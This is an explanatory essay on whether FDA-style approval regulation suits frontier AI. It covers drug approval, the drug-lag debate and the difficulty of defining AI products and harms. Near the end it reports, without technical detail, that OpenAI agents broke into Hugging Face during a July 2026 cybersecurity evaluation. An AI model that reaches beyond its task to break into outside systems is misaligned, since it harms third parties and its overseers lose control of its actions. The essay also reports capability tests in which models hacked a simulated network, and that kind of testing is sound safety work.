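# Limits of the FDA analogy for regulating advanced AI

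## How the FDA's power works and what would be copied for AI

Under a proposed "FDA for AI", a developer would have to satisfy a government regulator that an advanced AI model is safe before releasing it. The name refers to the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Most versions of the proposal cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. No federal statute yet requires these models to be approved.

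Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on October 6, 2026, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* for the magazine *Entrepreneur*. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives his argument in more detail. Hinton said that a company cannot simply invent a drug and sell it. It has to persuade the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars, and he argued that AI should face at least as demanding a process. He guessed that only a year or two remained before the situation became far worse. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that the idea had impressed him at a closed briefing for US senators. He does not want AI development stopped, and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel more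 than to its brakes.

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt published "An FDA for Algorithms", which argued for a federal agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, traces similar proposals from that year on. They reached Congress in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, which was openly hostile to the idea, reported that senators and witnesses cited the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for a new agency. In his Senate evidence, Marcus asked for an FDA-like regime that "evaluates large-scale deployment, balancing risks and benefit". In 2024, in remarks reported by GeekWire,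 he again asked whether a risky new system's benefits to society outweigh its harms. In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published "Safe before sale" by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, which drew on the FDA's oversight of the life sciences and argued for approval at several points between a model's development and its use.

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that White House officials were studying an order under which future models would reach the public after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But Tech Policy Press found that the draft order left compliance voluntary for AI developers, and President Trump cancelled it an hour before the signing. On June 2 he signed another order, which set up a framework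 for the government to vet the national-security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

So one phrase now covers voluntary vetting, compulsory licensing and several things in between. It is easier to see what a country would be copying by looking at the drug system itself.

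### From molecule to market

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, describes how the agency regulates drug development in a paper with Carson Ezell, *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A firm develops a molecule and tests it on animals, then has to register it with the FDA as an investigational new drug before giving it to people. The agency can stop a human trial at this point, so its control starts years before the firm applies to sell the drug.

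Human testing then runs in three phases. Phase I tests for basic toxicity, usually in people who do not have the disease. Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in patients. Each trial needs an endpoint, the outcome it measures to decide whether the drug works or causes harm, such as survival after five years or the number of heart attacks. The FDA sees the trials and their results at about the same time as the firm does, though not in the same detail.

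The firm next assembles a new drug application, which contains the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label that must draw on those results. The company that submits the application, called the sponsor, often did not discover the molecule. FDA staff review the application and decide whether the sponsor may market the drug for a stated indication, meaning a particular disease or use. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the main cost of this kind of regulation is the experiments that precede the decision, and Hinton's billion dollars is a cost of the same sort.

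After approving a drug, the FDA can still require further studies (Phase IV trials), inspect factories, police advertising, collect reports of adverse events, order changes to the label and take the drug off the market. But its control is weaker at this stage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. The AI Now Institute (2024) draws a similar lesson for AI, that a regulator has the most power, and a company the strongest reasons to comply, before the product goes on sale.

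### Testing and veto

Carpenter and Ezell call this type of system approval regulation. Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to test a product before some further activity, such as releasing it, and uses the test data to decide whether all or part of that activity may go ahead. Approval regulation needs both the required tests and the power to decide based on their results. Many governments restrict market entry without a system like the FDA's. One of Carpenter and Ezell's examples is the European Union's AI Act, which makes providers of high-risk systems assess their conformity with standards beforehand. Governments can also require tests without having a veto. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results to the government, but the reporting rule did not let officials hold back a model because of those results.

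The two powers are more effective together than apart. A regulator that can only ask for tests has to rely on goodwill or fines to get them done properly. If a firm cannot sell without acceptable results, it has a reason to follow the regulator's instructions on how to run the trial, and the regulator has a reason to check. The tests in turn give the regulator evidence for its decision. Without them, it would be judging products that the seller knows far more about.

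The veto also changes how much testing firms do. In formal models by Carpenter and others, the regulator wants stronger evidence before launch than the firm does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm left to itself would stop testing and launch once it thought a drug 70 percent likely to be safe and effective, but the agency approves only at 90 percent. The firm then keeps paying for trials past 70 percent as long as the profit it expects from approval exceeds the cost of the next trial, and it drops the drug if closing the gap looks too expensive. These extra trials are the purpose of the veto, and they would not happen if the agency merely inspected whatever evidence the firm chose to collect.

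An approval agency takes its tests partly from existing science. The FDA's standards developed alongside changes in pharmacology and experimental method, and cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, did much to shape the agency's view of phased trials.

By this definition, the events of 2026 in Washington fall short of an FDA for AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described how an export-control order froze the AI company Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and how the firm then negotiated their release for two and a half weeks with no established rules. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) concluded that the government might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, and complained that no one knew what would make the models safe enough to release. The complaint is fair, but it weakens the comparison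 with the FDA, because a drug company knows which trials it has to run. If the government can block a release without stating what test a model must pass, the firm doesn't know what to aim for and loses the incentive to test that makes approval regulation more than a barrier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for something closer to the definition, an agency with the power to block unsafe models, though his example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. One of the more detailed designs, *Certified Safe* (2024), also starts from the FAA. It would require developers to get authorization before training any model if the planned training would use more computation than some large threshold. The applicant would have to describe the model, its expected capabilities and its security. While training runs under supervision, the regulator would list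 the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the results satisfied the list, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions of deployment. The procedure comes from the FAA, but its central features are the ones Carpenter and Ezell find in drug regulation, namely required tests and a decision that depends on them.

### Reputation as a source of power

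A legislature could write testing requirements and veto power into a statute, but Carpenter's 2010 book *Reputation and Power* suggests that the statute explains only part of what the FDA can do. FDA-regulated products make up about 20 percent of American consumer spending, according to *Certified Safe*, and the agency depends on the companies it regulates for most of its evidence about new drugs. Yet those companies mostly do as it asks, often without a formal order.

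Carpenter attributes this to bureaucratic reputation, meaning what an agency's audiences believe about its competence, aims and conduct. The FDA's audiences include Congress and the White House, judges, drug companies, doctors, scientists, patients' groups, journalists and regulators abroad. They do not all want the same thing, and the agency has to deal with all of them. An approval that pleases a patients' group may alarm pharmacologists who think the trial was too small.

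These audiences judge the agency on four dimensions. Its performative reputation depends on whether it gets its job done well. Its moral reputation depends on its ends and means, and above all on whether it protects the people it exists to protect. Its technical reputation depends on its scientific skill, and its procedural reputation on whether it follows the accepted rules in reaching a decision, whatever the decision is. These dimensions can conflict. For example, a flawless five-year review might improve an agency's technical reputation among statisticians but ruin its performative reputation among everyone waiting for the drug.

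The power that rests on these beliefs comes in three forms in Carpenter's account:

- Directive power is the ability to make others act, for instance to add a warning to a label or recall a batch.
- Gatekeeping power is the ability to let a product into the market or keep it out.
- Conceptual power is the ability to shape the terms in which other people think about the subject, such as what counts as an effective drug or an adequate trial.

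Conceptual power is the least obvious of these and may reach furthest. Regulation did much to define the phases of drug trials, yet researchers and investors around the world describe a drug as being "in Phase II" as if the phases were a fact of nature. Dozens of national and regional regulators now run broadly similar approval systems.

Reputation strengthens all three. Judges are slower to overturn an agency whose science they trust, doctors hesitate to use a drug it has doubted, and Congress is more willing to give it more authority. The standard example is thalidomide, a sedative that FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey declined to approve in the early 1960s. When the drug proved to cause severe birth defects abroad, her refusal became public proof of the agency's vigilance. Reputation also makes an agency wary of conspicuous mistakes. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* is among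 the critiques that blame this wariness for the drug lag, the delay before patients get useful medicines.

Drug companies also have a financial reason to care what the FDA thinks of them, because they will need its approval again. Patents help make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so even a prosperous company depends on getting new drugs approved. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a good standing with the agency can raise the chance of approval and shorten the expected wait. A firm might be tempted to ignore a request for a new safety warning on a drug already on sale, since doing so might protect this year's revenue. But the same agency will review the firm's next five applications, and even a few months' delay on each could cost more than the warning would, so the firm has a reason to comply even if the FDA makes no threat.

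The incentive is weak for a company with one product and no others planned, and the record on follow-up studies suggests that it does not secure full compliance even from companies with many products in development. Still, it gives the agency influence over products it has already approved, which permission to enter the market would not give by itself.

### What drug approval depends on

The system also depends on conditions in the drug industry that its admirers rarely mention. Carpenter and Ezell list six, several of which regulation helped create.

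The regulator has to identify the product. In medicine, the product is defined by the molecule more than the firm, and legal categories such as "investigational new drug" and "new molecular entity" mark where one product ends and another begins. Because the product is stable, the agency can pool evidence from the thousands of patients who have taken it. The regulator also has to identify the firms. It usually knows which ones are developing a drug, because development is expensive and a company that wants a patent has to come forward and claim the molecule.

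The third condition is that tests can measure the risks. Countless things could go wrong with a drug, but in practice regulators know where to look. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and reviewers can draw on extensive research into how to detect liver damage, how likely it is and what it leads to. Trials also tend to produce enough adverse events for ordinary statistical analysis.

Two further conditions are that the regulator knows when testing is taking place and knows that development is taking place at all. Registration, hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians all make testing hard to hide. Health insurance does much to make development visible, though it wasn't designed to. Insurers generally pay for listed products from licensed providers, which leaves little room for a secret medicine with a mass market. Some activity escapes anyway, and the paper gives the examples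 of nutritional supplements and home-grown cannabis.

The last condition is an industry and a set of professions that support approval regulation. The number of drug companies is large but manageable, and far fewer work on any one disease. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best where a few large firms dominate, but they acknowledge that no one has proved it. The FDA also relies on doctors and other health professionals, who enforce their own standards and decide which patients receive a drug once the agency has approved it.

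Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI currently meets these conditions, but they treat this as an empirical question. They tell readers not to take their argument as "an impossibility result", since policy or changes in the industry could create the missing conditions. They also decline to judge whether approval regulation is the best policy for drugs. A reader can therefore think the FDA does more good than harm and still doubt that its model would transfer to AI, or think the FDA is far too slow and still accept that an AI regulator could combine tests and a veto in the same way, with a different standard of proof.

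## The charge that approval agencies delay too much

An approval agency can let a harmful product through (wrongful approval) or hold a beneficial one back (wrongful delay). Economists have argued for half a century that the FDA, in trying to avoid wrongful approvals, causes far too much delay. In 2026, opponents of an FDA for AI adopted this argument and much of its evidence. Some of that evidence counts against approval requirements in general, but some counts only against how the FDA runs them.

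### Peltzman and the 1962 amendments

The best-known study concerns the 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments, which Congress passed after the thalidomide disaster. Companies had previously only had to show that a new drug was safe, but the amendments made them prove that it worked as well. They also gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people, and ended a rule that let a drug go on sale unless the agency rejected it within sixty days.

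In 1973 the Chicago-school economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. As *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) explains, his model used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict the number of new drugs each year, mainly from the size of the prescription market two years earlier. The reasoning was that a large market encourages research, and companies at the time needed about two years to develop a drug. The model matched the years before 1962 well. For the years afterwards it predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced only 16.

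That fall would be welcome if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman tested this by comparing demand for new drugs just after launch with demand four years later. If advertising had been fooling doctors, demand should have fallen as they learned better, but he found little sign of that. Seidman's *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* reports Peltzman's resulting estimates that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because competition weakened. According to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

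The weakness in Peltzman's argument is that he blamed the amendments for the whole gap between 41 and 16. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious, whatever the law required. Better toxicology would have made testing more expensive even without the amendments.

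Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* finds that FDA officers were judging whether drugs worked long before 1962. Seidman quotes FDA Commissioner George Larrick's testimony that a dictionary definition of "safety" would have kept insulin off the market, so the agency had to consider effectiveness when it judged lifesaving drugs. Peltzman's baseline therefore included some review of efficacy, and his comparison can't isolate what such review costs. Still, the FDA could not demand proof of efficacy before 1962, and the growth in paperwork suggests how much changed. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for one new drug in 1958, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

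Grabowski and his co-authors tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by using Britain as a control. British companies faced the same science and the same shock from thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Assuming that regulation caused none of the British decline, they estimated that tighter American rules had multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which explained a little over a third of the total rise in cost. The control is imperfect because the British figures cover only two years before the American law changed, Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, and the American rules raised costs for British companies that wanted to sell in the United States. The last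 two problems make the British decline steeper, so the estimate probably understates the effect of the American rules.

Peltzman was probably right that the 1962 amendments slowed innovation and wrong to give them all the blame. The implications for AI are less obvious, because the main new requirement in 1962 was proof of efficacy. Most proposals for AI approval would require developers to show that a model is safe, and leave customers to find out whether it is useful. The FDA's control over trials, which also dates from 1962, is closer to the power an AI regulator would have.

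### Visible and invisible victims

Peltzman measured the cost of delay, and the economist Alex Tabarrok has done much to popularise an explanation of why an agency would tolerate it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, on Daniel Klein and Tabarrok's site FDAReview.org, sets out the explanation. When an approved drug injures a child, reporters interview the parents and Congress holds hearings. When a child dies because a drug is still under review, the parents may never learn that it existed. Officials who want to protect their careers will therefore worry more about the injury. Tabarrok writes in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the victims of delay lie in an "invisible graveyard".

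Henry Miller, a former FDA official, recalls that in the early 1980s his team was ready to approve a genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The anecdote shows the incentive to delay, though the harm here was slight, since the FDA approved the insulin about five months after the company applied.

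Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, are the standard example of serious harm from delayed approval. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that another beta-blocker, practolol, could have saved ten thousand American lives a year. Practolol is an awkward example, though, because its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s after they seriously damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings.

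Tabarrok's *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* cites a broader estimate, made by Dale Gieringer in 1985, that the FDA's extra strictness prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade while its delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. These figures suggest that the FDA was too strict, but they don't show that a country would do better with no approval system, because Gieringer was comparing the FDA with foreign regulators that approved drugs sooner. Most evidence on the drug lag has the same limitation, and the lag itself shrank in the 1990s.

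Tabarrok goes further, asking why the FDA must judge a drug's efficacy for its first use if the medical profession can judge it for later ones. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it off-label for others that the agency has never reviewed. In one survey, 81 percent of AIDS patients had received at least one drug this way, and a government study put the share of cancer patients at 56 percent. Doctors rely on journals, colleagues and reference works for these decisions, and the main reference work recognised new uses on average two and a half years before the FDA did.

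This is a good argument against compulsory proof of efficacy, but it gives little support to a regime without safety approval, because a drug prescribed off-label has already passed the FDA's safety tests for some other use. Off-label prescribing can still cause harm. In the 1990s, doctors combined two approved appetite suppressants as "fen-phen", and manufacturers withdrew one of them in 1997 after evidence linked the combination to heart-valve disease. Tabarrok replies that testing every combination would do more harm to health than good. An AI regulator that checked only for severe dangers and left usefulness to the market would, if anything, resemble the arrangement he praises.

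Both of these works by Tabarrok are about medicine, and other writers applied the argument to AI. Maxwell Tabarrok, a different writer, wrote "AI Regulation is Unsafe". He has argued that firms can be better than governments at weighing future costs, because an asset's price reflects what it will earn later, while a politician near the end of a term has no such stake in the future.

### Does pressure for speed correct the bias?

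If officials feared only wrongful approval, they would never approve anything. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models an agency that also pays a political price for waiting. The agency watches trial results that reflect a drug's true danger plus random noise:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the true danger, and σz(t) is the noise. The longer the agency watches, the better it can estimate μ, but it learns less from each extra month than from the one before. It approves when its estimate of the danger falls to a threshold of δA minus the value of waiting for more information, where A is the political payoff from approval and δ is a discount rate.

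Early in a review the agency has a lot to learn, so the threshold is strict, and the agency keeps waiting even when a simple comparison of costs and benefits already favours approving the drug. As the uncertainty shrinks, the threshold relaxes towards δA. The payoff A is larger, and the expected wait therefore shorter, when more people have the disease, when more citizens lobby on each patient's behalf, and when fewer treatments exist. The FDA sped up its reviews of AIDS drugs in the late 1980s and early 1990s under pressure from organised patients, which fits this pattern.

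Carpenter's model is evidence against the claim that agencies face no consequences for delay, but it also supports much of Tabarrok's criticism. Political pressure depends on how well patients have organised, so treatments for a rare disease with no campaigners can still wait too long for approval. The model also predicts faster approval for companies the agency knows well, sometimes even when their safety record is worse than average. Carpenter shows that this sort of advantage can arise without favouritism, though critics often blame it on large firms capturing the regulator.

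After a change in the law in 1992, drug companies began paying user fees to the FDA, which in return hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines. Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, reports a 50 percent increase in review speed. More staff seem to account for much of the increase. Carpenter and co-authors (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that each additional 100 FDA staff was associated with reviews that were 3.3 months shorter. Some of the delay that critics attribute to excessive caution therefore came from a shortage of staff, which a legislature can fix without ending the approval requirement.

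Tomas Philipson and three co-authors estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. As an extreme upper bound, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at about 56,000 life-years. On these figures, the FDA had been too slow.

Deadlines may make approvals less safe, however. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found more safety problems after launch among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers responded with a revised analysis. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. These findings can be consistent with those of Philipson's group, which studied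 the overall effect of faster review rather than decisions made in a rush. Hiring more reviewers may speed up review safely even if fixed deadlines do not.

The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, later joined by Leah Isakov, calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug the FDA should accept in a trial, in work that Tabarrok discusses in his 2015 essay. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. They calculated that the best limit was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients with advanced disease within five years. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 percent, stricter than the usual limit. By this analysis, the FDA is wrong to apply the same standard to diseases that differ so much in severity.

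### What a month of delay has to buy

A simple calculation shows how the stakes change the answer. Let p be the chance that a product would cause serious harm, d the chance that a review catches the problem, and H the size of the harm. Let b be the benefit lost in each month of delay and t the number of months. Review is worth having if

p × d × H > b × t

The numbers below are invented. In every row p = 0.02, d = 0.5 and b = 1.

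| Case | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H = 100, one month | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H = 100, ten months | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| H = 100, ten months, as felt by an agency that bears a tenth of the delay cost | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H = 5,000, ten months | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The second and third rows illustrate Tabarrok's complaint. Society loses 9 from a ten-month review, but an agency that hears only a tenth of the complaints about delay is indifferent to whether the review happens. In the last row, the harm is fifty times larger, and the same review is clearly worthwhile.

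Even then, ten months may be too long. If a one-month review would catch problems just as often, the gain would be 49 instead of 40. To justify an extra month, the chance of catching a problem must rise by one percentage point if H is 5,000, or by fifty points if H is 100. A defender of long reviews therefore has to show that longer testing catches problems a shorter review would miss.

The two sides in the AI debate talk past each other because they focus on different terms in the formula. People who fear catastrophe argue that H is enormous, and people who fear delay argue that b is. If H is 5,000 and b is 50 per month of delay, a one-month review only breaks even. Nobody has measured p for a frontier model the way drug trials measure side effects.

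### Extending the argument to AI

Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, linked the White House's vetting plans of May 2026 to Anthropic's Mythos model. Opponents of the plans quickly cited the drug lag. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opens with the example of beta-blockers and invokes the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for drugs to be approved. The essay argues that delaying an AI model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because it would slow progress across the whole economy, from reading medical scans to finding security flaws. It also argues that large companies can survive a delay that would put a start-up out of business.

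Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance argued in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that risk-averse officials might block a lifesaving medical service on a hunch that it could give bad advice. As evidence of the FDA's caution, he noted that it approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, although the number in testing had risen from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000 from 2022 on. The comparison proves little because drugs take years to test, and most of those that entered trials in 2022 could not have been ready for approval by 2025.

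Critics compare the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. But the first figure includes the time spent discovering the drug, and the second is a product's useful life. Review times make a fairer comparison. In 1996–98, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, companies spent an average of 5.9 years between registering a drug for human trials and applying to sell it, and the FDA then took 1.4 years to decide.

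Even the shorter of those periods would fit Anthropic's release schedule badly. The UK AI Security Institute reported test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic then announced Mythos 5, followed by Mythos 5.2 in November. A 1.4-year review of Mythos Preview that began in April 2026 would have ended around September 2027, after Anthropic had already replaced the model twice. The 30-day limit in the June 2026 order is about a seventh of the time between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2. That limit is much easier to defend, though the order's framework is voluntary and lacks the FDA's formal veto.

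Reducing the time officials take to decide would have a limited effect. In a comment on drug approval published by Econlib (2016), Klein argued that saving a month or two at the end of the process matters little when the FDA also governs the years of testing beforehand. That fits Carpenter and Ezell's view that the main cost lies in testing. For AI, the delay would depend mostly on which tests a regulator required and how many of them developers would have run anyway.

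Each month of delay may also do less harm than the comparison with medicine suggests. A patient with an otherwise untreatable disease loses everything the new drug would have offered, while someone waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the last one and loses only the improvement. If every release came a month late, users would stay a month behind the frontier, and the gap would not grow unless the wait also discouraged investment. For some uses the improvement could still matter a great deal, such as when a new model can find security flaws that its predecessor missed.

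Delay also creates a risk that people will use unsafe alternatives while they wait. Mulligan found that any accounting of delays to COVID-19 vaccines had to include the unproven and potentially harmful remedies people used in the meantime, which the FDA did not control. Businesses waiting for an AI model to be approved might similarly turn to one outside the regulator's control.

An AI regulator might face more pressure to act quickly than critics say the FDA does. AI developers are rich and well connected, and have many users who would notice a missing product. Trump's last-minute cancellation of the May order suggests that the government listens to more than the case for caution. In the formula, such an agency might count more than a tenth of the harm from delay and less than all of the harm from a disaster.

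The drug-lag argument applies least well to AI where it assumes that mistakes correct themselves. Klein and Tabarrok argue on their site that wrongful approval is the less dangerous error, because a bad drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and a withdrawal, while nobody notices the good drug that never arrived. This reasoning holds if the harm is limited and the product can be recalled, but not if the first serious accident is catastrophic or developers have already published a model's trained parameters.

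In "Regulating Transformative Technologies", first circulated in 2023, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be dangerous. Sectors that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up if no disaster occurs. When the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because it is more important to learn first whether it is safe. The enormous benefits that critics expect from AI can therefore be a reason for slower adoption, since an AI model that can do more good in every industry may also be able to do more harm there.

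The paper supports caution, but not necessarily an FDA. It finds that a rule treating all sectors alike generally does not produce the best outcome, which suggests allowing AI into low-risk uses early and holding it back where mistakes would be hard to undo. The argument also depends on society learning something while it waits. If a model's dangers appear only when people use it, a regulator would learn little from keeping it in the laboratory for another year and might learn more from a small, closely watched release.

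## What an AI approval test would measure and what would escape it

Delaying a model's release while a regulator tests it makes sense only if the tests reveal something about the harm the model would do. Drug trials usually do, because everyone agrees on what the product is and which injuries to look for, but neither is settled for frontier models. If a developer also publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), the regulator cannot correct a mistaken approval.

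### What counts as the product

The FDA approves a drug as a fixed molecule for a stated indication, but a general-purpose model has no indication. The same model can draft letters, write software and advise a chemist, and its developer cannot list in advance what customers will do with it. Customers can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples, or by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through long tasks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either change can alter the risk, so a regulator has to decide which changes create a new product.

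Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra parameters. If every adapted model needed approval, the regulator would have so many to inspect that it would miss more dangers. If no adapted model did, a developer could get a harmless model approved and someone else could make it harmful a week later. A threshold based on computing power doesn't help much, because fine-tuning uses so little. President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in training. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observed that this was just above the largest model then in use, so the rule covered no model on the market.

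The definition of the product also determines which evidence a regulator can pool. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of patients, which puts the risk below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. If those patients are instead split evenly among ten versions of the drug that may differ in toxicity, the regulator has only 300 patients per version and can conclude only that the risk of each is below about 1 in 100. Thousands of companies may run one AI model with different instructions, tools and extra training, so a year without accidents at one company may reveal little about the risk at another.

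It is also unclear when regulation should begin. A failed drug harms nobody while it sits on a shelf, but Carpenter and Ezell note that a thief could steal an unreleased model and use it. They therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run. Tests can also harm outsiders before a regulator that acts only at release would step in. In an August report, the evaluator METR described how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

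AI Now proposes applying FDA-style approval mainly to applications. Software that reads mammograms has something close to an indication, and a regulator can compare the cancers it finds with those that radiologists find. AI Now wants developers to prove that such products are both safe and effective. It also wants regulators to consider the people affected, who are often not the customers. Employers buy hiring software, for example, but its mistakes harm job applicants. AI Now doubts that anyone can identify beforehand all the possible harms from the base models underneath these applications. For these models, it recommends compulsory documentation, including of the training data, and suggests that financial regulators' treatment of systemic risk may be a better guide than the FDA.

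This is a sensible way to regulate diagnosis or hiring, but it leaves out most of the dangers that led people to propose an FDA for AI. Criminals who use a general-purpose agent to break into networks will not submit that use for review. Companies that deploy a model may also lack the access and expertise to test it as thoroughly as its developer could. Financial regulation offers only a partial substitute. Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product's release, and the stress tests that preceded the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

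### Which harms to count

Drug reviewers already understand liver damage well, and it is a good endpoint because doctors can detect it with a blood test or a scan, hospitals can agree on what counts as a case, and researchers can count cases across thousands of patients.

To show what a regulator would need to know about AI, Carpenter borrows a simple model from insurance:

X(t) = Σ Yᵢ, for i from 1 to N(t)

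Here N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, Yᵢ is the cost of the i-th event, and X(t) is the total harm. In the simplest version, events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the cost of an event does not depend on how many have already happened. The expected harm per year is then the yearly rate times the average cost. For example, if a drug causes an average of five cases of liver failure a year, at an average cost of $400,000 each, its expected harm is $2 million a year, which a regulator can compare with its benefits.

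A regulator cannot use past events to estimate the rate and average cost of an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Analysts normally estimate the rate by dividing the number of events by the years of observation, and the average cost by dividing the total cost by the number of events. With no events, the rate is zero and the average cost is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The usual formula for the variance of the rate also gives zero, so the absence of observed events is treated as a precise measurement showing that there is no danger.

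In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI may be worse, because nobody can complete the list. They also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst past harm as the worst possible, as when a town builds its flood wall only as high as the worst flood on record. In Carpenter's model, the largest Yᵢ so far would be a poor guide to the next one if AI made new kinds of attack possible. But Carpenter and Ezell also reject the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rules because someone can imagine the end of the world.

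They conclude that an FDA for AI faces two main obstacles. The first is enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on developers. The second, which they think may matter most, is that AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks of drug trials, because nobody has established reliable indicators of catastrophic risk.

### Capability tests as surrogate endpoints

Drug regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about, such as tumour shrinkage for survival. An AI regulator could likewise test whether a model can do something dangerous before anyone has used it to do so.

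A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the real outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often came before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths. Researchers discovered the error because they could count the deaths. They cannot yet check tests of dangerous AI capabilities in the same way, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare the results with.

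*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a good example of such a test. The institute tested whether a model could, by itself, find and exploit a way into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's design had passed a security review, and the institute had not planted any way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

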